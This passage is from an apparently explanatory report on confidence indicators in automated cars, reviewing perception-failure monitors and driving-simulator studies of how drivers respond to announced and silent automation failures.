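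The car also cannot compare its output with the truth as it drives, because to detect that it had missed a pedestrian, it would need to know that she was there. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) contrasts this with other kinds of software, where a monitor can often check the system's actual state directly.

One remedy is a monitor that looks for pictures in which a miss is likely. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this with a detector that found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. They first tried three existing methods that flag unfamiliar pictures. Given one picture in which the detector had missed somebody and one in which it had not, these methods would pick out the one with the miss only 53 to 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did little better than chance because the pictures with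 misses did not look unusual.

The team trained its own monitor on labelled examples of misses. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, more general image model and flags a picture when the two don't match. It would pick out the bad picture 93% of the time. When the team discarded the flagged pictures, which included 5% of the good ones, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the rest.

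The benefit was much smaller in new conditions. In pictures with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in pictures that the monitor had accepted. Across six unfamiliar kinds of picture, including cartoons and sketches, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the monitor reaches 85% on both familiar and new kinds of picture, but their results support this only for the familiar ones.

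### One fault that disables both

The monitor also has to use the same image as the detector. If glare has completely hidden a pedestrian in that image, a second model cannot detect her either. An indicator's reliability therefore depends on what it shares with the automation, which cannot be determined from their separate failure rates.

Suppose the automation fails in 1% of cases, and the indicator would read normal regardless in 10% of cases. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.1% of cases (10% of 1%), and the indicator flags nine in ten failures. If they are completely dependent, every failure could occur in the cases where the indicator would read normal regardless. Silent failures would then occur in 1% of cases, ten times as often. This is the highest possible rate, because the automation fails in only 1% of cases.

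Partial sharing is more realistic. Let a fraction q of the automation's failures come from a fault that also disables the indicator, and let the indicator miss 10% of the others. The share of failures that it announces is then

s = 0.9(1 - q)

If a fifth of failures are shared, s falls from 0.9 to 0.72. If a little over a third are shared, s falls below 0.59, the break-even point for the supervisor in the worked example who had mostly stopped checking. Her indicator would look no worse in everyday driving, because its overall failure rate could be the same.

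Engineers therefore need to test the indicator on cases in which the automation has failed. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) mentions "checker coverage", a concept for estimating how often a design with a primary system and a checker will fail. A hundred randomly chosen stretches of road would include about one automation failure, which would provide almost no information about coverage. In a hundred failures, the engineer would expect the indicator to miss about 10 if its errors were independent of the automation's, and up to 100 if they were not.

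Adding a second model does not guarantee independence, or even usefulness. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the general image model alone to flag unfamiliar pictures, the share of people found rose only from 64.3% to 65.2%. With labelled examples of misses, still using that model alone, the share reached 69.1%. The large improvement came from combining those labels with the features of both models, so much of it may come from better training rather than independence.

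A second sensor provides a more independent check. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) cites a method that compares camera images with lidar data to find perception errors. Lidar provides its own light, so it may detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses in the dark. But heavy snow can degrade both sensors, and a disagreement between them does not by itself show which one is right.

When a single language model both answers a question and judges the answer, the misconception that produced a wrong answer can also lead it to judge that answer correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this self-assessment as a basic source of miscalibration in chatbots and proposes a way to reduce the miscalibration without retraining the model.

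### A display stuck at normal

Even a perfect confidence estimate is useless if it doesn't reach the driver. The program that computes it might crash while the display keeps showing the last value it received. A display might also show green by default and change only when a fault message arrives, so it stays green if the connection breaks. Because the display in a reliable car is green nearly all the time, a driver can't easily tell a frozen display from a working one.

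Carmakers already guard against a simple version of this fault. Tesla's *Car Status*, a page of its owner's manual, tells owners to contact the company if the airbag light does not flash briefly as the car prepares to drive. The flash shows that the light can come on. A similar start-up test of a confidence bar would catch a dead display but not one that froze an hour later. The panel could catch a later freeze by checking for a new reading several times a second and showing a fault when none arrived. Even this check could miss a frozen camera picture, because the software can keep computing new readings from it.

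## Driving experiments in which the indicator works

The simplest way to test a confidence indicator is with one that works correctly. In a simulator, the car meets something it cannot handle, a display or takeover request signals this, and the experimenter records where the driver was looking and how well she took over. The results are mostly favourable. Their implications for over-trust depend on the comparison group, because some of those drivers received a takeover request and others received no warning.

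### Drivers who took over sooner or more smoothly

*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) was an early test of the uncertain-looking face mentioned above. People supervised a highly automated car while doing secondary tasks. For one group, the face appeared on the instrument panel when the situation was unclear, for example when the vehicle ahead was driving in the middle of two lanes. The other group had no information about uncertainty. Neither group had takeover requests, according to *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), so the drivers had to decide when to step in. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol intervened with more time left before a collision. They also trusted the car more, even though they were more aware that it could fail.

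This study compares a confidence indicator with no indicator, which studies do less often than one might expect. It shows that a symbol can help when it appears at the right moments, but not how carefully the same drivers watched the road when the symbol was absent.

Helldin and colleagues (2013) used seven bars on the instrument panel to show how well the car could currently drive itself. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) reports that drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other tasks, yet took control faster than drivers without them. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) mentions that the drivers with the bars also said they trusted the car less. Helldin and colleagues took the lower ratings as a sign of better-calibrated trust, but lower trust in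 the car did not make these drivers watch the road more. They may have trusted the bars to show them when the car was in difficulty, which a questionnaire about the car alone would not measure.

Kunze and colleagues added eye movements and workload to the measures earlier researchers had used. Their 34 participants rode along a simulated motorway at 70 miles an hour for 20 minutes while searching for targets on a tablet. For one group, the instrument panel showed a stylised heartbeat and a number that rose from 50 to 140 beats a minute as fog thickened and the car became less certain. The panel also flashed red at each increase. The automation failed once, in thick fog, when a stopped vehicle blocked the lane. Both groups received a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit it, so the researchers were measuring what the heartbeat added to a request.

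Kunze and colleagues compared where drivers looked in the last 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, and in the 40 seconds before that, when the view was clear. In the fog, drivers with the heartbeat indicator spent about 22 percentage points less of their time looking at the search task and about 22 points more looking at the road. Drivers without it did not change their behaviour significantly, although they could have seen the fog by looking up. After the request, drivers with the indicator responded only slightly sooner, and that difference may have been due to chance. But they kept a larger safety margin. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the other drivers, and they swerved less sharply.

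People who had the display reported working harder and solved fewer search puzzles, even in clear weather. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12% of their time looking at the heartbeat, and several complained of having to keep checking it. Kunze and colleagues doubted that drivers would keep up this effort if the car went on performing safely. They cite a study in which people began to miss changes in a visual uncertainty display after using it for a long time, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

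In clear weather, drivers with the heartbeat indicator made more monitoring glances than the others. Kunze and colleagues counted glances at the heartbeat as monitoring, along with glances at the road and the instruments, so some of the extra glances may have come from drivers watching the indicator instead of the road. The increase therefore may not mean that the indicator made drivers more watchful when it read normal. Drivers also looked at the road more when the indicator showed a problem, which is easier to interpret.

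### Less anticipation, safer gaps

In *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, He, Kanaan and Donmez (2021) recorded what drivers did before any warning. They studied anticipation, which means noticing early signs of trouble and acting, or getting ready to act, before the danger is obvious. A driver who waits for her car to alert her should anticipate less.

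Their simulated car steered and kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, but as a Level 2 system it still required the driver to watch the road. It could brake at only about 0.3 g, so it could not always stop in time if the vehicle ahead braked hard. Drivers could match phrases on a tablet beside the dashboard whenever they liked. The researchers paid a small bonus to encourage this but told drivers to put safety first.

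The 48 participants, half of them novices and half experienced drivers, were split equally between three displays:

- The baseline display showed only whether the automation was on. It gave no warnings.
- The capability display added takeover requests and up to four green bars, which appeared to lie across the road ahead. Four bars meant that the car could cope even if the vehicle in front stopped dead, and fewer bars meant that it could cope only with gentler braking. If the vehicle ahead braked and the car could cope, the bars turned orange. If the car could not cope, they turned red, a brake symbol appeared and the driver heard three beeps.
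- The traffic display had all of this and a small picture in the corner of the windscreen, which showed the surrounding vehicles that mattered, their possible paths and any conflict between them.

Each driver met eight situations over four drives of about six minutes each. In four of them she had to act to avoid a collision, and in the other four the car could manage by itself. In one situation, a line of vehicles came up behind a slow tractor on a country road and braked one after another. An attentive driver could see the tractor and the closing gaps for about half a minute before the vehicle directly ahead of her braked. When she had to act, the line was shorter and its lead vehicle braked harder. In the other situations, vehicles cut in front of her or traffic braked for a stranded truck, and the signs were visible for roughly 10 to 13 seconds.

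The takeover request came only once the danger was obvious, for instance when the brake lights directly ahead came on. A driver who waited for it lost all the time in which she could have seen the danger coming.

The table compares the two richer displays with the baseline. The gap is the time the car would need to reach the vehicle ahead at its current speed, and the table uses the smallest gap in each event. *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles* (He, 2020), a doctoral thesis on the same experiment, gives the differences in seconds.

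| Compared with the baseline | Capability display | Traffic display |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of anticipating | About a quarter | About 2.6 times |
| Time until first look at a sign of trouble | Longer | No significant difference |
| Share of time looking at the signs | Lower | No significant difference |
| Share of time looking at the tablet once signs were visible | Higher | Lower |
| Smallest gap when the driver had to act | 0.27 seconds longer | 0.55 seconds longer |
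| Smallest gap when the car could cope | 0.35 seconds shorter | No significant difference |

The capability display clearly reduced checking. Drivers using it took longer to first look at the signs of trouble than at baseline (p ≈ 0.006) and spent a smaller share of their time looking at them (p ≈ 0.002). Once the signs came into view, drivers with either of the other displays spent less time on the tablet, but drivers with the capability display did not significantly reduce their tablet use.

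None of the 16 drivers with the capability display intervened before the danger was obvious in any of the 128 situations. Some moved a hand or foot into position and then waited for the takeover request. This looks much more like waiting for the request than watching the indicator, because the extra attention went to the tablet. However, the display's bars were overlaid on the road, so a driver could see them and the traffic in the same glance.

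The measure of anticipation is partly subjective, because three people judged from recordings whether each driver had acted or prepared to act. They did not know how experienced the driver was, but He and colleagues do not say whether they knew which display the driver was using. One of the judges was He himself, and he acknowledges that looking specifically for anticipation may have biased them. The glance measures are less open to this bias, and their results for the capability display match the judges' ratings.

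Despite looking less, drivers with this display kept somewhat safer gaps than the baseline group when they had to act. The improvement of 0.27 seconds is about seven metres at 60 miles an hour, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.53 seconds. The baseline drivers were also at a severe disadvantage because they received no warning in any of the four situations that required action, whereas drivers with the other displays received one every time unless they had already intervened.

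When the car could cope, the drivers with the capability display kept smaller gaps than the baseline group. These situations show reliance because no takeover request came and none was needed. Baseline drivers could not tell that the car would manage, and some presumably slowed down to be safe. It was therefore reasonable for the drivers who could see orange bars to leave the car alone, but if the bars had been wrong, those drivers would have had less room to recover.

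### Were the bars or the beeps responsible?

The experiment by He and colleagues did not test the capability bars separately from the takeover requests. Drivers may have looked at the road less because they had the bars, because they expected to hear beeps, or both. A fourth group, with takeover requests but no bars, could have separated these explanations. It could also have shown designers what adding bars would do in a car that already has takeover requests.

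The heartbeat study helps somewhat because both of its groups had a takeover request, and the group that also had the display looked at the road more. The two studies still don't establish that requests reduce checking and confidence displays increase it, because they measured drivers' gaze at different times. Kunze and colleagues found the increase while the heartbeat was at its fastest, whereas He and colleagues recorded drivers' eyes before any warning had come. The same display could easily have both effects, drawing drivers' eyes to the road when it shows trouble and letting them look away when it doesn't. The worry about over-trust concerns the time before a warning, so He and colleagues' measurements are more relevant to it.

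### The surrounding-traffic display as a remedy

Drivers who had the traffic display anticipated most often and kept the longest gaps when they had to act. They looked at signs of trouble on the road about as much as the baseline group did, so adding the traffic picture seems to have undone the drop in checking seen with the capability display.

It may have done this by giving drivers a reason to look up. A driver who sees a tractor in the picture knows what to look for, whereas green bars show only that the car can cope for now. The benefit varied with driving experience. Experienced drivers with the traffic display kept longer gaps than novices did, even though they more often looked at the tablet for over two seconds at a time. He and colleagues suggest that the experienced drivers understood the picture more quickly.

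However, the traffic picture is an indicator too, and in this experiment it was perfect. The simulator supplied the exact position of every vehicle, while a real car would need detailed maps and radio messages from other vehicles or the roadside. To avoid clutter, the researchers showed only the vehicles relevant to the coming conflict. Deciding which vehicles are relevant is a large part of anticipating trouble, and the computer did that for the driver. If the tractor had been missing, a driver who had come to depend on the picture might have done worse than one with the baseline display, but He and colleagues did not test this.

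Drivers were also more satisfied with the automation when they had the capability display than when they had the traffic display. A carmaker that chose between the two by asking its customers might therefore choose the capability display, even though drivers anticipated least with it.

### How checking can fall while safety rises

People who look at the road less can take over more safely. We should expect this if a warning always comes, and cutting back on checks can then be rational. The following example uses invented numbers.

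A driver without an indicator looks at the road half the time and at her tablet the other half. When the vehicle ahead brakes, she brakes one second later if she is looking at the road and three seconds later if she is looking at the tablet, so her average delay is two seconds.

She then gets a takeover request that always works, and her habits change. She now looks at the road only a fifth of the time, but the beeps make her look up from the tablet, so that she brakes after 1.5 seconds even when she was looking away. Her average delay is

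0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.4 seconds

She responds sooner although she looks at the road less than half as much as before. If the beeps fail to sound, she is back to a three-second delay whenever she is looking at the tablet, and the average becomes

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 seconds

This is worse than her two seconds before she had the request. The braking times that Inagaki and colleagues measured followed the same order.

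An experimenter who tests only working requests will see the delay fall from 2 seconds to 1.4 but will never see the 2.6-second delay. Likewise, in the earlier formula for the share of failures caught, sw + (1 - s)m, s is 1 if the indicator announces every failure, so only w, the driver's success with announced failures, affects the result. The drivers with the capability display would have had the same gaps in the situations that required action whether they would have caught most silent failures or none.

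The glance data give some reason to expect that these drivers would have caught fewer silent failures than the baseline group, because they looked less at the signs of trouble, but we can't say how many fewer. In an earlier experiment in He's thesis, experienced drivers of an automated car anticipated trouble more often than novices, even though they did not look at the signs more than novices did, so the amount of looking is an imperfect guide to how much a driver notices.

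### Interrupting the video

If drivers look away from the road because something on a screen interests them, one remedy is to hide it temporarily. Gerber and colleagues compared this remedy with an uncertainty bar in an experiment with 215 people. Participants rode in a simulated Level 3 car for about 14 minutes while short documentaries played on a transparent screen in front of them. They also had to press a button when they saw a certain roadside sign, which gave them a reason to look past the video.

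One of the four groups had only the video. The second also had bars beside the video that grew and turned from green through yellow to red as uncertainty rose. For the third, the words "check environment" replaced the picture whenever uncertainty was high, though the sound continued. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

The uncertainty ratings came from eighteen experts rather than a car's own software. The experts had watched a recording of the drive and rated how unstable or complex each moment seemed, and the researchers averaged their ratings. The bars and interruptions therefore depended on human judgements, which are likely to be more sensible than the confidence scores of a detector that has missed something.

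The table gives the average number of seconds each group spent looking at the video area, based on the 209 people with usable eye-tracking data. The third column is the first minus the second and covers the times when the bars were red or the picture was interrupted.

| Group | Whole drive | Low or medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473.3 | 429.6 | 43.7 |
| Bars | 511.8 | 465.4 | 46.4 |
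| Interruptions | 376.5 | 351.7 | 24.8 |
| Bars and interruptions | 354.5 | 331.7 | 22.8 |

The group with only the bars looked at the video about 39 seconds longer than the group with no indicator, but this difference was not significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 48 seconds less to 126 seconds more. Gerber and colleagues nevertheless describe the bars on their own as having negative effects. They base this partly on a video showing where each group was looking, in which the group with the bars seemed late to notice a pedestrian who might step into the road. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the first author picked out such differences by eye, with each group's display visible.

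The last column suggests that the bars may also have failed to draw people away from the documentary when they turned red. During those periods, people with the bars watched it for about as long as people without them, though the researchers did not test this difference separately. The heartbeat did draw drivers away from their search task, possibly because its panel flashed red at each increase, because the drivers could see fog when they looked up, or because searching for targets is less absorbing than watching a film.

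The interruptions had a larger effect, partly because there was nothing to watch while the video was interrupted. But even when the video was playing and uncertainty was low or medium, people in the two interrupted groups spent 78 and 98 seconds less looking at the video area. After an interruption, they kept glancing back at the road in a rhythm that the researchers call "echoes". Perhaps the message reminded them to stay ready, or got them into the habit of switching between the video and the road.

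This result matters for silent failures, when the car fails while its confidence is high and no confidence-based interruption comes. A driver who keeps looking up between interruptions has some chance of noticing such a failure herself. The interruptions might increase unprompted checking, which the capability display seems to have reduced. But the ride was short, and the habit may not last.

It is also unclear how much the extra looking helped. The four groups did not differ significantly in how many of the roadside signs they noticed or how quickly they pressed the button. Gerber and colleagues included the signs mainly to make people divide their attention, and they did not measure takeovers. The video was partly transparent and lay over the view ahead, so some people who seemed to be watching it may have been looking through it at the road. But the interruptions seemed to do little harm,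 since the viewers' ratings of the system and memory of the documentaries were about the same as in the other groups.

Two more recent driving-simulator studies of attention address related questions. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) compares where drivers direct their attention in the two modes. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), the researchers varied the traffic and the secondary task and related drivers' eye movements to how well they took over. Such work can help establish which eye movements predict a good takeover.

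### Asking the driver to monitor

Lu and colleagues tried a simpler signal. Their simulated car asked the driver to watch the road, but not to take control, as it approached places where it might need help. Such a request could rely on maps and satellite positioning instead of the car's cameras, so the car could still ask the driver to look even if a camera failed to detect a pedestrian. But it could ask only at places that somebody had marked in advance as risky.

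The researchers recruited 41 people and analysed the driving of 38. Each person played a game on a tablet while the car drove through towns and countryside, and tried two systems in a varied order. One system sounded a gong and gave the message "Please monitor" 12 seconds before every zebra crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request followed seven seconds later, when five seconds remained before a collision. The other system gave only the takeover request.

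With monitoring requests, drivers already had their eyes on the road at 61 of 68 takeover requests, compared with 15 of 67 without them. They also braked 0.44 seconds sooner on average, and the shortest time to collision rose from 2.56 to 2.83 seconds. Most crossings had no pedestrians, but the drivers almost never braked needlessly. Of the 38 drivers, 31 preferred the system with monitoring requests.

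Between crossings, drivers looked at the road about 18% of the time with monitoring requests and 16% without, a difference that could easily be chance. There was no sign that the requests made drivers check less, but they were checking very little anyway, as a Level 3 system permits. The drives were short, and the benefit could fade if the requests come too often. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which frequent notices of low confidence that required no response led to a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding a warning that is usually unnecessary.

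In a final drive, the car asked the driver to monitor as usual, but the researchers withheld the takeover request when two pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians. All three had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and said afterwards that they had been expecting a takeover request. The researchers had told the drivers beforehand that a request would come only if the car detected the danger.

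The other 35 drivers braked later than they had with a request, although practice should have made them quicker. On average, they braked 2.37 seconds after the first pedestrian became visible, compared with 1.82 seconds at the second crossing where they had received both requests. Their shortest time to collision fell from 2.91 seconds to 1.98 seconds. Some may have been waiting for the takeover request, like the drivers with the capability display who got ready to brake and then held back, and an eye-tracker would record such drivers as attentive.

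The final drive does not establish that takeover requests made drivers worse than they would have been without them, because every driver had used the requests before and there was no comparison group that met the same pedestrians without that experience. The 35 drivers who braked did so about as quickly as they had with a takeover request alone, when they took 2.30 seconds on average. They may just have lacked the help of the second signal. The failure was also only partly silent, because the car had already asked the drivers to watch the road. Without that prompt, most of them would probably have been looking at the game.

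## Driving experiments in which the indicator gives no warning

In the last of Lu and colleagues' drives, the car issued no takeover request, but it had already asked the driver to watch the road. In two of the eight failures in Gaspar and colleagues' experiment, drivers didn't get even that prompt. The simulated car drifted onto the shoulder while its display continued to indicate no problem.

### Sixty drivers and two silent failures

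The researchers recruited 60 drivers aged 25 to 40 and assigned them at random to one of three displays. The first group had only the green icon and the takeover request. The second also had the confidence bar, and the third had the bar and a chime that sounded when it dropped to yellow, five seconds before the request. Everyone first practised for about ten minutes and experienced two failures, both with a takeover request. The main drive lasted about 40 minutes and included six failures with a request and two without.

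In the announced failures, drivers who had the bar, with or without the chime, looked up sooner after the request than drivers with only the icon. Drivers with the chime also took control sooner than everyone else, but Gaspar and colleagues report no significant difference between the silent bar and the plain icon in how soon drivers took control.

The researchers measured response times from the takeover request, when drivers with the chime had already had five seconds' notice. Their faster response is a real benefit, but it may owe more to the earlier alarm than to knowing how confident the car was. The silent bar is more revealing because nothing sounded when it turned yellow, so the drivers who looked up sooner had perhaps been glancing at it between questions.

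Drivers rarely acted on what they saw, taking over before the request in only 25 of the 360 announced failures. If the groups were equal in size, the chime sounded before about 120 of those requests, so drivers who heard it must usually have waited for the request. Waiting was fairly sensible, since four of the ten drops to yellow were false alarms.

Only one of the 60 drivers took over in time in both silent failures. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane, and in seven the driver took control only then. Gaspar and colleagues don't say what happened in the rest. Some drivers may have looked up earlier and done nothing, and others may never have looked up.

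After the drive, the researchers asked people how likely they would have been to take back control if the car had not alerted them. On a scale from 1 (very likely) to 7 (very unlikely), the average answer was 3.88, close to the middle. Gaspar and colleagues call this an obvious distortion. The average could come from 60 people who were all unsure or from a mix of confident and doubtful people, but either way it is far more optimistic than the result. These people had also just been through two silent failures, which makes their optimism odder. Perhaps many of them did not realise that the jerk had been a rescue.

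Gaspar and colleagues report the silent-failure figures for all 60 drivers together, so the figures can't show whether the bar made things worse. In the abstract of the later journal version, *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving* (2022), Shull, Gaspar and colleagues conclude that the bar with a chime may improve takeovers compared with the bar alone or no feedback. The abstract does not mention the silent failures.

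A breakdown by display might not have settled the question anyway. The 2019 report seems to imply that the other 59 drivers recovered from neither failure in time. If so, all the successes came from one person, and two of the three groups had none. The plain-icon group would then have caught at most two of its 40 silent failures, or 5%, which leaves almost no room for the bar to lower the rate. The quiz had already taken nearly all of the drivers' attention.

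### A paid quiz and an automatic rescue

The researchers meant the quiz to be absorbing. Drivers answered trivia questions in five-minute rounds of 30 and reported their score to an assistant in the room. They expected $35 for taking part and another $15 if they got more than 150 answers right, though everyone received the $15 in the end. Forty minutes allows eight rounds, so a driver working at that pace needed about 19 right answers per round and could not watch the road much while getting them.

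Drivers who missed a silent failure lost no money and hit nothing. If a driver had not corrected the car within five seconds of its furthest drift, the simulator re-centred it and the automation continued. The simulator also intervened when a driver ignored a takeover request for six seconds, so anyone who had been slow once had reason to believe that the car would correct itself. Even after a takeover request, some drivers finished a trivia question before responding. Gaspar and colleagues acknowledge that people may put the secondary task first more readily in a simulator, where the risk is much lower.

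The rescue also cut short the time drivers had to succeed. The failures therefore include some drivers whom a rumble strip might have alerted a second or two later on a real road, along with others who would have crashed.

The drivers were not complacent in the strict sense. The researchers had told them to do the quiz, and Gaspar and colleagues treat the car as a Level 3 system, which permits this. Both practice failures had come with a request to take over, so drivers had little reason to expect a failure without one. The result is still good evidence that a person absorbed in a tablet will miss a gradual drift almost every time, but it is poor evidence about the bar.

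The favourable results also call for caution, because the silent bar's only clear advantage was that drivers looked up sooner, which does not mean they were ready to drive. In another part of the experiment, the tablet went black 0.3 seconds before three of the six takeover requests, to free the driver's attention. Drivers then looked up sooner but took control later than when the tablet stayed on.

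### Why every driver in Leeds noticed

An experiment at the University of Leeds seems to contradict the Iowa result. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) put 30 drivers through 12 failures each, with no takeover requests. (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as a game on a screen.) The drivers took over after all 360 failures.

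| | Iowa | Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without a request, per driver | 2 in about 40 minutes | 12 in about 24 minutes |
| What drivers had heard beforehand | The car would issue takeover requests | The car would fail without warning |
| Display during the failure | Normal | Showed that the automation was off |
| Other tasks | Trivia quiz on a tablet | Reading road signs aloud, with or without a touchscreen game |
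| If the driver did nothing | The simulator re-centred the car | The car stayed in manual control |
| Result | 1 driver in 60 recovered in time both times | Drivers took over after all 360 failures |

Much of the difference comes from what the drivers expected. The Leeds instructions stated that "with no other warning, the automated system will fail", and failures then came every one to three minutes. Drivers were also told not to look out for failures, but that would be hard to avoid. Average response times fell from 2.21 seconds at the first failure of a set to 1.57 seconds at the third, which Louw and colleagues attributed to anticipation.

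The other tasks drivers were given matter as much. In both drives, the Leeds drivers had to read out words that appeared on signs beside the motorway. Each word appeared when the car was 250 metres away, about eight seconds at 70 miles an hour, and some signs stayed blank, so drivers had to keep checking. In one of the drives they also played a touchscreen game, finding the upward arrow in a grid of 16. Even then, about a third of their fixations in the ten seconds before a failure were on the road ahead. The signs kept making them look up, much as the interruptions did in Gerber and colleagues' experiment, whereas the Iowa quiz gave drivers no reason to.

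The Leeds failures were also easier to feel. The automation switched off completely and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, in a simulator that tilts and slides the whole cab. The researchers meant the shift to be hard to detect, but it was still a physical cue. The Iowa simulator had three screens and the controls of a real car, and Gaspar and colleagues do not mention a moving platform.

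The finding that every driver noticed is also weaker than it sounds. The car was in manual control after the failure and would have kept wandering until somebody steered, so Louw and colleagues counted late responses as well as prompt ones. In 50 of the 356 cases with complete data, the centre of the car crossed into the next lane before the driver had the automation running again, and 35 of those were in the drive with the arrow game. If we count only the cases where the car stayed in its lane, the drivers succeeded 86% of the time, which is still far better than in Iowa.

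Drivers took about 1.5 seconds to respond when they only read the signs, and about 2.2 seconds when they also played the game. Louw and colleagues swap these two averages in one sentence, but they state throughout that the game slowed drivers down. They add that people on real roads would probably be slower, because they would not be expecting a failure and might wait to see whether the car was really malfunctioning.

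### A driver who checks the panel

The Leeds failures were not strictly silent as this report uses the term, because the dashboard correctly showed, without a sound, that the automation had gone off, and drivers used it. In the drive with only the signs, the region around the dashboard display received 19% of fixations in the ten seconds before a failure and 33% in the two seconds after. With the arrow game, its share rose from 9% to 25%. That region also included the steering wheel and the driver's lap, so some of these drivers were probably looking at their hands. But many seem to have felt a twitch in the steering and checked the panel to see what it meant.

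This suggests that a confidence indicator can do harm in a way that has little to do with how often the driver looks at the road. If the same driver felt the same twitch, looked down and saw a full green bar, she might decide that she had imagined it and return to her game. Without the bar, she would have had to look at the lane. A normal reading can therefore mislead even a driver who has noticed something, just when she is most open to noticing more. Neither experiment tested this, because the display in Leeds was right and few drivers in Iowa noticed anything to check.

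Drivers who watch the road can also leave their lane or crash. In Leeds, 15 of the 50 lane excursions happened in the drive with only the signs, where about three-quarters of fixations before the failure were on the road ahead. Louw and colleagues compare this with a test-track experiment by Victor and others (2018), in which over a quarter of drivers crashed into a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it, despite detailed instructions about the car's limitations.

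### Letting the driver see what the car has missed

An undetected object doesn't shorten the confidence bar, but a display of the car's detections can reveal it. If the car draws a box around every pedestrian it has detected, any pedestrian without a box has been missed.

Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulated city. The car was a Level 2 system, and its displays appeared over the road itself, as if on the windscreen. Twelve drivers had no overlay. The others had one of three:

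- Boxes with labels around whatever the car had detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights. The researchers left out the numerical confidence scores so as not to overload the driver.
- A green line showing the path that the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded zone for its stopping distance.
- The boxes and the planned path together.

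Each driver met six hazards. Three were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. The car detected none of them and gave no takeover request. Depending on the driver's display, the box was absent, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

The overlays were therefore wrong about every hazard on which the researchers scored the drivers. Between those events, they accurately showed what the car had detected and planned. They never looked right during a failure, as they would if the car drew a box around a pedestrian and then failed to brake, so drivers who compared them with the road had a warning each time. The experiment tests whether people can use a display that reveals the car's mistakes, which is a more favorable case than a display that is itself misleading.

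An overlay seems able to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, up to a point. Drivers with the boxes rated their own awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no overlay, on a scale where the average was 5.2 and the maximum 7. They also rated it 0.45 points higher than drivers who had both the boxes and the path. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too cluttered.

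The planned path mainly raised trust. Trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged about 46, and the path added roughly 16 points by itself and 21 together with the boxes. Wang and colleagues count this in its favour, but the car had missed every hazard in the test, and the path on the display ran into some of them. If higher trust leads people to check less, raising it is a questionable aim for a display meant for silent failures.

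### Did the overlays help people take over?

Drivers took over in time in 186 of the 218 cases that Wang and colleagues summarise, or about 85%. With 48 drivers and six events each, there should have been 288 cases, and the paper gives no reason for the missing 70. If the missing cases were spread unevenly between the displays, leaving them out could have changed the results.

The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The reported benefit comes from a path analysis, which separates each display's indirect effect, through the driver's awareness, from its direct effect. The boxes raised awareness, and more aware drivers took over more often. This gives the boxes an indirect effect of 0.43 in the model's units, while their direct effect was almost zero. The planned path had an indirect effect of 0.33 and a direct effect of -0.34, for a total of almost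 exactly zero, though the direct effect could easily be due to chance. A carmaker would care about the total effect, and only the boxes look promising on that measure.

Even for the boxes, the role of awareness is uncertain. Drivers filled in the awareness questionnaire after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over. Braking successfully for a pedestrian may therefore have led drivers to rate their awareness higher, instead of higher awareness leading them to brake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such answers. They also contradict themselves about awareness at night, reporting it as lower than by day in their results table and higher in their discussion.

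The lack of a direct effect is weak evidence that the displays did nothing, because the groups were small. By the researchers' own calculation, they had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Darkness and hidden hazards had much larger effects. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later relative to the hazard at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later for hidden hazards than for visible ones. A missing box can't do much to warn drivers about a pedestrian who is still behind an advertising board, because nobody would expect a box there yet.

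The simulator paused as soon as a driver turned the wheel or pressed the brake far enough, so the researchers know when people reacted but not whether they would have avoided the collision.

Overlays have done better in similar experiments. Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2021), in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, found that a display projected over the view ahead had more potential to prevent crashes than their baseline display. During malfunctions, drivers had to take over without any request to intervene. With the projected display, they looked less at the instrument panel and trusted the car more. But they crashed often with either display, and the researchers concluded that partly automated cars in cities need some further safeguard.

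*Walking the Line*, an early account of a project led by Kyung Hun Jung, explains that the planned path is projected because a car at its limit may crash without issuing any request, and a driver who can see the path might notice in time. Wang and colleagues report that the finished study, *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* by Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), found better responses to silent failures. The U.S. Department of Transportation summarises a simulator experiment in which displays with trajectory pointers reduced collisions by 56 to 90%. These results are hard to reconcile with the zero total in Wang and colleagues' model, though with 12 drivers per display that estimate is rough.

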